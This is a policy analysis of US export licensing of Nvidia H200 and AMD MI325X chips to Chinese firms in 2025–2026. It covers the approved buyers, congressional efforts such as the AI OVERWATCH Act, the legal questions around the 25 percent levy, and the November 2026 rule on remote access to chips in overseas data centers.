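The House Foreign Affairs Committee made the numbers public on November 19, 2026, when it released licensing records for December 2025 to May 11, 2026. Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* reports that the Export Control Reform Act keeps such information confidential unless the committee decides that secrecy would be "contrary to the national interest".

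Companies applied to sell 3,444,160 chips to China. BIS approved 879,868, or about 26 percent, across 21 applications. The approvals covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, breaks down several approvals by supplier, and the table combines the suppliers' figures.

| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of all approved chips |
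|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| ByteDance | about 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Didi | 99,780 | 11.3% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| Others | about 358,000 | 40.7% |

Nvidia got approval to sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and AMD got approval to sell about the same number each to Didi and to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. This looks like a ceiling on what each supplier can sell to each buyer, although the published rule contains no such limit. Alibaba had sought about 950,000 chips, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*, whereas Tencent, Baidu and BYD received everything they had asked for. Alibaba's unmet request accounts for about a third of the gap between the chips requested and the chips approved. The 26 percent is therefore a poor measure of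 strictness, because applicants can ask for any number they like and some applications may still have been pending in May.

Even so, the approved total was large. It included nearly 580,000 Nvidia chips by The Washington Post's count, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The Commerce Department approved sales of AI chips to Chinese military firms*. If the other 300,000 were MI325Xs, which score about a third higher than the H100, the total came to nearly a million H100-equivalents, or around 5 percent of the world's AI computing power in May 2026. In less than six months, BIS had approved more than 17 times as many chips for China as the AI Diffusion Rule's national cap would have allowed India in three years.

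To ship 580,000 H200s to China under the 50 percent cap, Nvidia would need to have shipped at least 1.16 million to American customers, which is plausible. AMD would need American sales of about 600,000 MI325Xs, which seems like a lot for a company with a small share of the market, so BIS may have approved more chips than the cap would let AMD deliver.

Far fewer chips reached China than the US approved. The records mark the approved orders as not shipped. Roughly ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy H200s by May 2026, but none had received any, according to Outlook India. In July Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia then booked $2.4 billion in revenue from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, after Beijing relaxed its own restrictions on buying them. At $30,000 a chip, that would be about 80,000 chips, or 14 percent of the number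 BIS had approved for Nvidia. In November the company announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, including ones that already had licenses. The total of 879,868 is therefore the number of chips the US government was willing to allow, and it is roughly ten times the number China received, unless AMD shipped a great many that nobody has reported.

### The dispute over the buyers

The committee objected mainly to who got the approvals. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD account for 272,000 chips, or 31 percent, and all four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it considers linked to China's military. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" and doubted that Commerce had done a serious security review.

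The dates weaken the complaint somewhat. Tencent has been on the list since January 2025. The Pentagon added the other three in February 2026, quickly withdrew the listing and restored it only in June, after the approvals, as Business Today points out. So only Tencent, whose share was 17 percent, was listed when BIS made its decisions. The Pentagon's list also mainly restricts whom the US military may do business with. It does not determine who counts as a "military end user" under the export rules, so BIS could approve Tencent without breaking its own conditions. Whether it should have is still open to question, because another part of the same government had reached a different conclusion about the company.

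Obscure buyers are a more awkward problem for Commerce. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the committee, described two companies in the records, Maginfra and Beijing New Matrix Information Technologies, as "fake companies". New York Times reporters visited their offices in China and found them empty. Mast said it would be a tremendous concern if Commerce had approved them. Under the January rule, the exporter describes the buyer's security and customer checks, and a buyer with an empty office should fail on both counts if someone inspects it.

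Commerce answered that its decisions follow the January rule, under which an application must meet "significant additional national security-related requirements" to escape the presumption of denial. It also said the Nvidia and AMD allocations had each been judged to carry little risk of diversion. Nvidia said the review had taken more than six months and the licenses came with strict conditions and limited volumes. Neither explained why 75,000 chips is a safe number for Alibaba and 950,000 is not, and BIS has published no reasoning that would let an outsider judge.

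Rationing by buyer also depends on keeping the Entity List up to date. In July 2026 Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that Commerce had added no Chinese companies to it since the previous October, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. He accused Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip" in talks with Beijing.

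### Congress and the AI OVERWATCH Act

Congress had already considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have required American chipmakers to serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China and other arms-embargoed countries. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Nvidia lobbied against the provision with White House support, and negotiators removed it in December. A month later, BIS added a similar requirement to its rule for the H200, under which exporters must certify that their sales won't come at the expense of American orders. BIS can drop this requirement at any time, which it could not have done if Congress had written it into law.

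Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, days after Trump agreed to the H200 sales. The bill borrows from the procedure for large arms sales. Commerce would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before licensing the sale of any chip at least as capable as the H20 to China or another country of concern, and Congress could block the license by enacting a joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2, after adding a two-year ban on selling Blackwell chips to China (Axios, *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*, 2026).

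Some of Trump's supporters saw the bill as an attack on his authority. The activist Laura Loomer warned that a Democratic House could use it to "greenlight" chip sales, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, endorsed a post criticizing the bill, as Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reports. Loomer misread the bill, which would let Congress block a license but not grant one. Even blocking one would be difficult, because the president could veto the joint resolution, and probably would if his own administration had proposed the license. Opponents would then need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Trump vetoed resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia in 2019, and the Senate failed to override him. The bill's notice requirement might matter more, because lawmakers would learn about an approval 30 days beforehand instead of six months afterward.

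The ban is the stronger part of the bill. Trump has said he does not want China to have Blackwells, so for now the ban would mostly write existing policy into law. But he had also inherited a policy of refusing H200s, and BIS reversed it with a rule that took effect the day it was published. With a statutory ban, Congress would have to agree to any such change. Nvidia and AMD lobbied against the bill in September 2026, arguing that broad restrictions would speed up China's development of its own chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*.

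In July, the Senate put the measure into its version of the fiscal 2027 defense bill, but the House version had no comparable provisions. Pressure to include them grew in November, after reports that US intelligence suspected a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of working for China. The White House helped write new language on Chinese access to chips in overseas data centers, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), though the administration did not endorse the package.

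Accounts differ on how long the revised ban would last. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China or giving Chinese companies remote access to them. Eastland, writing on December 4, reports that the bill would block Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months. In both accounts, the ban would cover only chips more advanced than the H200, so the January rule and its 50 percent cap would survive.

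On December 3 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval negotiators needed to attach the AI OVERWATCH Act and two other chip bills to the final defense bill. By December 5 neither chamber had voted on the final text. Some of the disputes over the bill were unrelated to chips. Twelve senators wanted to remove provisions on military cooperation with Israel, according to Yeni Safak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. One of them, Elizabeth Warren, is also a cosponsor of the AI OVERWATCH Act. If the bill fails, its chip provisions will lapse when the new Congress meets on January 3. Their supporters would then have to start again, with Democratic majorities in both chambers and a likely House speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, who has backed the restrictions.

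## How does the levy on chip sales to China work, and is it lawful?

The 25 percent charge on H200s bound for China is legally an import tariff, even though the chips enter the United States only to be re-exported. The Trump administration first tried a simpler arrangement, in which Nvidia would give the government part of its revenue. Federal law forbids fees for export licenses and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the charge's legality depends largely on whether it really is a tariff on imports.

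### From 15 percent to 25

When Trump agreed in August 2025 to license Nvidia's H20 for China, he said he wanted the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to "pay us as a country something". They settled on 15 percent of the proceeds. The H20s would go straight from Taiwan to China, so US customs officers had nothing to tax, and weeks later Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia thought it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion in H20s that quarter, which would have brought the government $300 million to $750 million. Sales came to about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's next earnings call, so the government's share would have been about $7.5 million.

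The rate went up with the H200. Huang told members of Congress on December 1, 2026, that Trump first asked for 50 percent. Huang suggested 15, Trump decided on 25, and Huang accepted, as Cameron (2026) reports from the transcript in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*. By this account, the rate came from negotiation rather than from an estimate of how much the sales might harm American security.

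Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified behind closed doors the next day. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says Teter had warned the company that it had no legal or constitutional way to simply hand profits to the government. Meeks says the administration then "concocted a workaround" using a tariff (The New Republic, *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*). He concludes that "they were trying to do something illegal" (Shilov 2026, *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*).

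Meeks opposes the sales, and this is his summary of Teter's testimony. Even if the summary is accurate, the testimony would show that the parties knew a direct payment was unlawful, but not that the tariff is unlawful. Lawyers often tell a client that one way of doing something is illegal and then look for a legal one, and that may be what happened here.

### One chip's trip through customs

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but BIS's January 2026 rule requires a laboratory test in the United States before the chip can go to China. When the chip arrives in the United States, the importer declares it to customs and pays the duty that Trump imposed in Proclamation 11,002, signed on January 14, 2026. After the test, an exporter with a license can ship the chip to China.

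The proclamation describes the taxed chips by their performance. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), sets two narrow bands:

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Chip that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band 1 | 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | Nvidia H200 (15,832 and 4,800) |
| Band 2 | 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | AMD MI325X (20,919 and 6,000) |

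An H100's memory is too slow for the first band, and Nvidia's newer B200 is too powerful for either. The H20 is too weak for either band, so the proclamation would seem to impose no levy on an H20 licensed for China today, even though the arrangement began with that chip.

Most H200s that stay in the United States are exempt. The proclamation excludes chips for American data centers, repairs, research and development, startups, consumer products, civil industry outside data centers and the public sector. The Commerce Secretary can add other uses that strengthen the domestic supply chain. The law firm White & Case describes the chips still subject to the tariff as "not intended for use in the United States" in its alert *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*.

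That is nearly right, but the annex defines a US data center as one needing more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, enough for tens of thousands of chips. A bank that imports 500 H200s for its own server room does not clearly fit any exemption, so it might have to pay unless the Commerce Secretary excuses it. This detail matters for the legal argument.

The proclamation also denies "drawback", the refund that American customs law normally gives on goods that are imported and then exported again. Drawback usually returns nearly all of the duty, so without this clause the government would have had to give most of the money back. Foreign trade zones, which customs law treats as outside the country for most duties, may leave another gap. The duty falls on goods "entered for consumption", and goods held in a zone can ordinarily go abroad without being entered that way. The proclamation has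 a clause on such zones, but it doesn't expressly tax chips that leave one for another country. Nvidia has little reason to test this, because it needs BIS to approve its next license.

### What the levy could raise

At a reported price of about $27,000, the duty on one H200 is $6,750.

| | Chips | Value | 25 percent duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer's allowance from Nvidia | 75,000 | $2.0 billion | $506 million |
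| All the Nvidia chips that BIS had approved by May 2026 | 580,000 | $15.7 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Nvidia's licensed sales to China, August to October 2026 | about 89,000 | $2.4 billion | $600 million |

The last row is the closest to actual revenue, but it is probably too high. The $2.4 billion covers all of Nvidia's licensed Hopper chips, not just the H200, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* points out. The government does not seem to have published its receipts from the tariff. Nvidia is no longer shipping, so new receipts from its chips should be close to zero.

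The calculation also assumes that customs values a chip at the price the Chinese buyer pays. Customs value is normally based on the sale that brings the goods into the country. If Nvidia imports chips that it has bought from its manufacturers in Taiwan, the taxable price could be much lower. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 75 percent in August 2026, so its products cost it about a quarter of their selling price. A duty on that cost would be roughly $1,700 a chip. The Congressional Research Service noted that the original announcement also didn't specify what the government's 25 percent would be a share of.

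About 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing to let them in, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. At $27,000 each they would be worth $16.2 billion, nearly seven times Nvidia's reported sales. Nvidia may not have booked these chips as sold yet, or the count, which comes from two anonymous sources, may be wrong. If the chips did go through American customs at full value, the importer has already paid about $4 billion in duty on them. If China never admits them, the importer could not recover that money through drawback, the usual refund, because the levy doesn't allow it.

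### Does the tariff adjust imports?

Trump relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of a product if the Commerce Secretary finds that the quantity or circumstances of those imports threaten national security. The Secretary reported in December 2025 that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10 percent of what it needs.

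The president can clearly use Section 232 to charge money. The Supreme Court upheld license fees on imported oil under this section in *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976). In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Court contrasted that law, which never mentions tariffs, with Section 232, which it said does authorize duties.

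The dispute is about whether this particular duty adjusts imports. In *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, Vivian Dong (2026), a lawyer at a legal advocacy group concerned with AI safety, argues that it does not. The Secretary found that America depends on foreign chips, but Dong writes that the tariff exempts almost every foreign chip America uses. It mainly applies to chips that would never have entered the country if BIS had not required them to be sent there for testing. Dong adds that if Section 232 does not cover the charge, the president has created a tax, which only Congress may do.

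The timing also seems to weaken the government's case. Trump announced the H20 deal four months before the Secretary's report, and the H200 deal about two weeks before it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a court might see the administration as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", the reverse of what the statute allows.

The government can argue that Nvidia could avoid the duty by making its China-bound chips in the United States, which is the proclamation's stated aim. Saving $6,750 a chip is a real incentive, although it would be odd to set up a new production line for an aging chip whose sales to China are capped. The government can also argue that the tariff may apply to some domestic users, like the bank with its server room. Courts have traditionally deferred to presidents on Section 232, though they may defer less since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper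 Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which held that judges must interpret statutes for themselves.

Dong makes the stronger argument about the tariff's purpose. But a judge reluctant to question a president's stated reasons could still uphold the tariff, because the proclamation contains the findings the statute requires and uses a tool the Supreme Court has approved.

### Is it a fee for a license?

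The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) bars the government from charging a fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. The 15 percent deal for the H20 looks like a plain violation, since Nvidia was to pay in return for its licenses. The 25 percent tariff on the H200 is harder to classify because BIS's rule does not mention it, customs collects the money, and a company whose application fails does not have to ship the chips or pay the duty.

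Dong thinks this only changes which government office collects the money. To use the license, the exporter must send the chips through the United States and pay to do so. The words "in connection with" are broad enough to support this reading, and the two measures took effect on the same day. The government would reply that the words "submission, processing, or consideration" describe paperwork, and that Congress meant to stop BIS from charging applicants for its time. No court appears to have interpreted the provision, according to the Congressional Research Service.

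A challenger would also have to get a court to hear the case. ECRA exempts BIS from the usual lawsuits over agency decisions, so Dong relies on an exception for agencies that plainly exceed their powers and break a specific, mandatory prohibition. Two earlier lawsuits against BIS failed because the plaintiffs could not point to such a prohibition. The fee ban would supply one, but the exception is very narrow, and in 2025 the Supreme Court compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in football. The challenge is also weaker because BIS, strictly speaking, charges nothing.

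### Is it a tax on exports?

The Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods "exported from any State", and the Supreme Court has applied this ban strictly. It struck down a stamp tax on bills of lading, the documents that go with a shipment, because every export needs one. It also struck down taxes on insurance for export voyages in *Thames & Mersey Marine Insurance Co. v. United States* (1915) and *United States v. IBM* (1996). But it has allowed general taxes that also fall on exporters, such as a tax on a company's whole net income.

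The question is therefore whether the chip tariff is a general tax on imports or a tax on goods because they are going abroad. It formally applies to imports, and an American-made H200 could be sent to China without being taxed. In practice, whether an imported H200 is taxed depends almost entirely on whether it will be re-exported. Dong cites the Court's statement that the "practical operation" of a tax matters more than its label.

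The government could defend the charge as a user fee, which the Constitution permits when a payment roughly matches the cost of a government service. This defense would be difficult because an independent laboratory does the testing, and processing the papers for a $27,000 chip costs no more than for a $2,700 one. In *Trafigura Trading v. United States* (2022), a federal appeals court rejected a similar defense of a per-barrel charge on exported crude oil. The administration does not seem to have made this argument for chips.

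The administration brought the H200 through the United States so that customs could tax it, but this made the chip an American export and strengthened the constitutional objection. A chip shipped directly from Taiwan to China might not count as exported "from any State", a question the Supreme Court has never settled.

This is the most serious legal problem because Congress cannot fix it. Congress could amend Section 232 to allow the tariff, or repeal ECRA's ban on fees, but it cannot authorize a tax that the Constitution forbids. The government's answers to all of these objections depend on the claim that the tariff and the exports do not fully overlap. Customs records could test this claim. If they show that no domestic user has ever paid the tariff and that it was collected on every H200 sold to China, each of those answers would be weaker.

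### Who could sue?

Nvidia and AMD are the most clearly injured by the levy, but they have the least reason to sue. If they won, the government could stop granting the licenses, and they would lose whole sales to avoid paying a quarter of the price. Huang told Congress that Nvidia would like a lower rate but that access to China was "a big gift". Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware in January 2026, but they asked for its records rather than asking the court to cancel the arrangement.

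Anyone else must show an injury that the charge caused and a court could remedy. Dong suggests many possible plaintiffs. Huawei and Cambricon now face American competition in China. Cloud companies may lose Chinese customers who can buy their own chips, and American AI developers face stronger Chinese rivals. Other buyers may wait longer for Nvidia's products, and companies such as Apple and Qualcomm compete with Nvidia for TSMC's manufacturing capacity.

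These injuries come from the licenses, not the payment. Dong answers that Trump would not have granted the licenses without the money, and Huang's account of the bargaining supports that. But a court might strike down the tariff and leave the licenses in place. Nvidia could then sell the same chips more cheaply, and Huawei would be worse off than before it sued.

Plaintiffs hurt by the levy itself have a more straightforward case. Chinese buyers may pay more because of it, and the Supreme Court has let customers challenge a tax on their suppliers, though Dong doubts that these buyers would want to risk their supply of chips by suing. American states could also argue that the levy reduces Nvidia's taxable profit, and so their tax revenue. Suppose Nvidia paid $600 million under the levy and made a tenth of its sales in California, which taxes corporate profits at 8.84 percent. The state would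 lose $600 million × 0.1 × 0.0884, or about $5.3 million. That is trivial for California, but a specific loss of tax revenue can be enough to let a state sue.

But California would have to show that Nvidia bears the cost of the duty. If Nvidia adds the duty to its prices and sells just as many chips, its profit does not fall and the state loses nothing.

### Who really pays?

Who bears the levy depends on whether Nvidia raises its prices. Its Chinese customers would pay if it added $6,750 to the $27,000 price of an H200, while its shareholders would pay if it left the price unchanged. Nvidia has said it might not be able to pass on "all or any" of the 15 percent fee on the H20, and Dong assumes the same for the H200.

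Judging by recent prices, buyers in China would probably accept paying another $6,750 per chip. By late October 2026, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, around three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA. That is more than $110,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. But the price partly reflects Beijing's import restrictions, and it might fall a long way if the chips in Hong Kong came onto the market.

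Nvidia could also afford to absorb the levy. If an H200 costs a quarter of its price to make, in line with the company's overall margin, Nvidia has $20,250 left per chip after production costs, and the levy would take a third of that. Even Trump's opening demand of 50 percent would have left $6,750. Nvidia would have more reason to hold back from selling to China if its factory space were scarce, because it could use the space to make a newer chip for an American customer without paying the levy.

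This is why a levy reduces sales much less than a ban does. Suppose Chinese companies would buy 600,000 H200s at $27,000 each, and would spend the same total whatever the price. If Nvidia passed on the whole levy, the price would rise to $33,750 and they would buy 480,000 chips, a fall of 20 percent. If Nvidia absorbed the levy, they would still buy 600,000. A well-enforced ban would end legal sales, although some buyers would turn to smugglers.

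The levy may not reduce sales at all, because BIS also limits the number of chips. Alibaba got permission for less than a tenth of the Nvidia chips it wanted. A 25 percent price increase would be very unlikely to cut its demand by more than 90 percent, so it would still want its whole allowance. Since the license limit sets how many chips Alibaba gets, the levy only affects how Nvidia, Alibaba and the US government divide the money.

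That division is the best economic argument for the levy. When a government restricts the supply of something valuable, whoever has permission to sell it can earn an unusually large profit, and the public may as well take a share. An auction would do this better because the charge would reflect what the permission is worth. BIS could decide how many chips China may have and let companies bid for the licenses. But an auction would conflict with ECRA's ban on fees.

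### Can a price reflect a security risk?

Economists often favor taxes on harmful activities such as pollution. If a ton of emissions does $50 of damage, a $50 tax makes the polluter take that damage into account, and emissions worth more than $50 a ton to the polluter continue. In principle, a chip levy could work the same way, with a charge equal to the expected harm to American security.

The 25 percent tariff depends on a chip's value, not on the harm it could do. The charge will therefore shrink as the H200 gets older and cheaper, even though the chip can do just as much computing. The charge is also the same whether the buyer is a ride-hailing company or a company on the Pentagon's list of firms linked to China's military. Harm probably doesn't grow in proportion to the number of chips, either. A few hundred H200s will not train a leading model, but tens of thousands in one place might.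 The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1974 that limits on quantity are safer than taxes when harm rises steeply beyond some point, because a regulator who misjudges the tax may let sales go past that point. His argument favors BIS's numerical limits over the levy for controlling risk.

The levy revenue also does not repair the harm. The government could spend it on defense or on catching smugglers, but the proclamation does not set it aside for either.

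The administration says the licenses deal with security, through testing and checks on buyers, and that the United States should then profit from the trade, so its case does not really depend on the levy reflecting risk. According to *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China*, the White House spokesman Kush Desai contrasted chips smuggled to unknown buyers with chips exported after "national security inspections to specifically designated end users". The Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* quotes a statement from Nvidia that the sales would support well-paid American jobs. The Star reports that Rich McCormick, a Republican congressman from Georgia, argued that selling to China would let American technology "continue to be the standard".

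On this view the levy is a bonus, and its small effect on sales is an advantage. But the 25 percent levy does nothing to track where the chips go, so much then depends on whether the checks on buyers work. Meeks says Teter was not aware of Nvidia verifying where any of the H200s had gone after shipment.

### Does the money affect the decision?

Critics worry that officials will start to see license applications as a source of income, because the government can collect $506 million by approving 75,000 H200s and nothing by refusing them. Cameron reports that Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House China committee, said of the H20 deal that export controls are not "casino chips".

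The approvals so far do not suggest that BIS is trying to raise as much money as possible. Granting Alibaba's full request would have raised up to $6.4 billion, but BIS approved less than a tenth of the request. The officials who review applications don't keep the money, and half a billion dollars is about 0.01% of annual federal revenue.

The incentive is stronger for the president, who negotiated the rate personally and can present the revenue as a success. The revenue could also grow. Huang told Congress that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government asked for 25 percent on its more advanced Blackwell chips, and he estimated that the Chinese market Nvidia has given up is worth about $100 billion a year. A quarter of that would be $25 billion, about 40 times the estimated duty on Nvidia's autumn sales. In early December 2026, Trump also said that he had considered having the government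 take a stake in Nvidia. As a shareholder, the government would gain from Nvidia's sales everywhere, including those that BIS is supposed to review.

### Taxing computing power more widely

The H200 tariff applies only when a chip crosses the border. A government could instead tax rentals of computing power. At an assumed $3 an hour per chip, 1,000 H200s rented out all year would earn $26.3 million, and a 25 percent tax on that would raise $6.6 million. This is almost the same as the one-time tariff on the chips, but the renter would owe it every year.

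Chicago already has a similar tax on a small scale. Businesses in the city that rent remote computers paid a rate of 11 percent in 2025. The tax depends on where the customer is, so moving the data center doesn't avoid it. Taxing foreign customers this way would be harder, because an American city or state can compel a local business to pay but has little power over a renter in Hangzhou. The government would have to collect from the cloud company, and a charge on services sold abroad could raise the export-tax problem again. Countries also disagree about whether they may put customs duties on digital transmissions.

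Other proposals would tax the use of AI models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that about 3 percent of the revenue from each use of a model might go to the government for redistribution. The tax was meant to share the gains from AI if it put many people out of work, so it would apply to customers in the United States as well as China. A low rate on a broad base suits that aim, because the government wants the activity to continue. Such a tax would do little to keep computing power away from a particular country.

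A tax on rentals or on sales of AI services would also miss computing that companies do for themselves. A startup that rents 10,000 chips to train a model would pay, while a large company that trains on its own 10,000 chips would not, which would give developers a reason to own their data centers. A tax on every operation a chip performs, whoever owns the chip, would treat them equally. To collect it, the government would need reliable meters inside private data centers, and it would be taxing the use of chips instead of their purchase.

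## Can a state control computing power rented abroad?

BIS's H200 licenses and the 25 percent levy both depend on chips going to China. Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could usually rent the same chip in Malaysia or Singapore, and no one needed US permission. BIS advised in January 2009 that its rules did not cover the sale of computing capacity, and reaffirmed that advice in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

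The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to close this gap while still regulating hardware. Permission to deliver a chip to a foreign data center now depends partly on who will rent it.

### Renting in Southeast Asia

As the chip controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips, according to the National Law Review. Malaysia had cheap land and electricity, and Wong reports in *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* that Microsoft, Google and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, all invested there. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centers (cited in 황, 2026, *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진*).

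According to Mondaq's *Post-Recission*, engineers from one Chinese company reportedly carried 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysia and developed models there that they planned to take home, using American chips that stayed in the country.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated that remote access to chips abroad could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* takes these figures from Nikkei Asia. The forecast may overstate what Chinese companies can rent now that the rules have changed.

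The US government first tried to regulate foreign rentals through the cloud companies. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The providers' foreign resellers would have had to run the same checks. The department does not appear to have finished the rule. It would have given the department information without stopping ordinary rentals, and it would not have covered a Malaysian company that owned its chips and had no connection to an American cloud.

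In May 2025 BIS advised chip sellers to look closely at buyers with data centers above 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt data center can run about 7,000 H100s if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. BIS also warned about military and intelligence uses, but a seller could apparently still supply a data center if it found that the customers were ordinary Chinese internet companies.

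### The November 2026 rule

BIS issued the new rule but did not write it. In its press release, BIS credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Nvidia had lobbied against the rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). The scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that denies diverting Nvidia chips to China, had made inaction harder to defend.

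The main provision, a new section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a license to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to some foreign data centers. The requirement applies if the supplier knows that the data center provides or will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. Aggregate TPP is the combined processing score of all the chips in a group. BIS will review applications case by case.

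Suppose a server maker in Taiwan sells 2,000 B200s to a data center in Osaka, which has promised 400 of them to Alibaba. Those 400 have a combined TPP of 14.4 million, so the sale needs a license. As the rule is worded, the license requirement applies to all 2,000 chips, because it covers any advanced chip going to a data center that serves Chinese companies on this scale. One large Chinese contract could therefore delay the chips the operator ordered for Japanese customers. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they sell to D:5 companies from the rest.

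The review standard for rentals is oddly mild. If Alibaba rents B200s in Osaka, BIS will consider the application on its merits, even though Alibaba would face a presumption of denial if it tried to buy them for a data center in Hangzhou.

### How much is 12 million TPP?

BIS did not translate the threshold into hardware. The National Law Review worked it out:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
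|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

A company can therefore rent at most 757 H100s, or 222 B300s, without a license. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* gives a November price of $7.19 an hour for each B300. At that price, 222 of them cost about $14 million a year.

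A cluster of 757 H100s is small for a leading developer but large enough to train a good model slowly. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, the chips would reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 13 months. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same processing power as H100s. The 757 H100s could do the same training in about five months.

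TPP measures speed rather than the total amount of work, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long a rental lasts. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s all year gets 18 times as much computing as one that rents 2,000 for a week, but only the second company's provider would need a license. A limit on chip-hours would better reflect how much training a customer can do, but it would be harder to apply because a provider has to decide whether it needs a license before the customer has used the chips.

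It is also unclear whose use counts toward the threshold. BIS's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), refers in its summary to computing supplied to "companies" in countries of concern, but later to "an entity". Ten startups with 100 H100s each would exceed the threshold if BIS adds up the use of all Chinese customers at a data center, but none would come close if it counts each customer separately. Most of the law firms describe a total for all such companies, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the supply to one company. Operators with many small Chinese customers need an answer before they can plan.

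### Two layers of customer checks

The license requirement depends on "knowledge", which under the EAR includes being aware that a prohibited use is highly probable. Sellers who try to avoid such knowledge by not asking questions take a risk, because a chip supplier must obtain information from the data center about its know-your-customer checks and be able to show it to BIS. If the data center refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

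In the first layer, the data center checks its customers, and in the second, the chip supplier checks the data center. For example, a Singapore software company might rent 1,000 H200s in the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru. The data center has to find out whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls the company, and the supplier has to find out whether the data center checked. According to the preamble, asking about control as well as headquarters should stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spinoffs.

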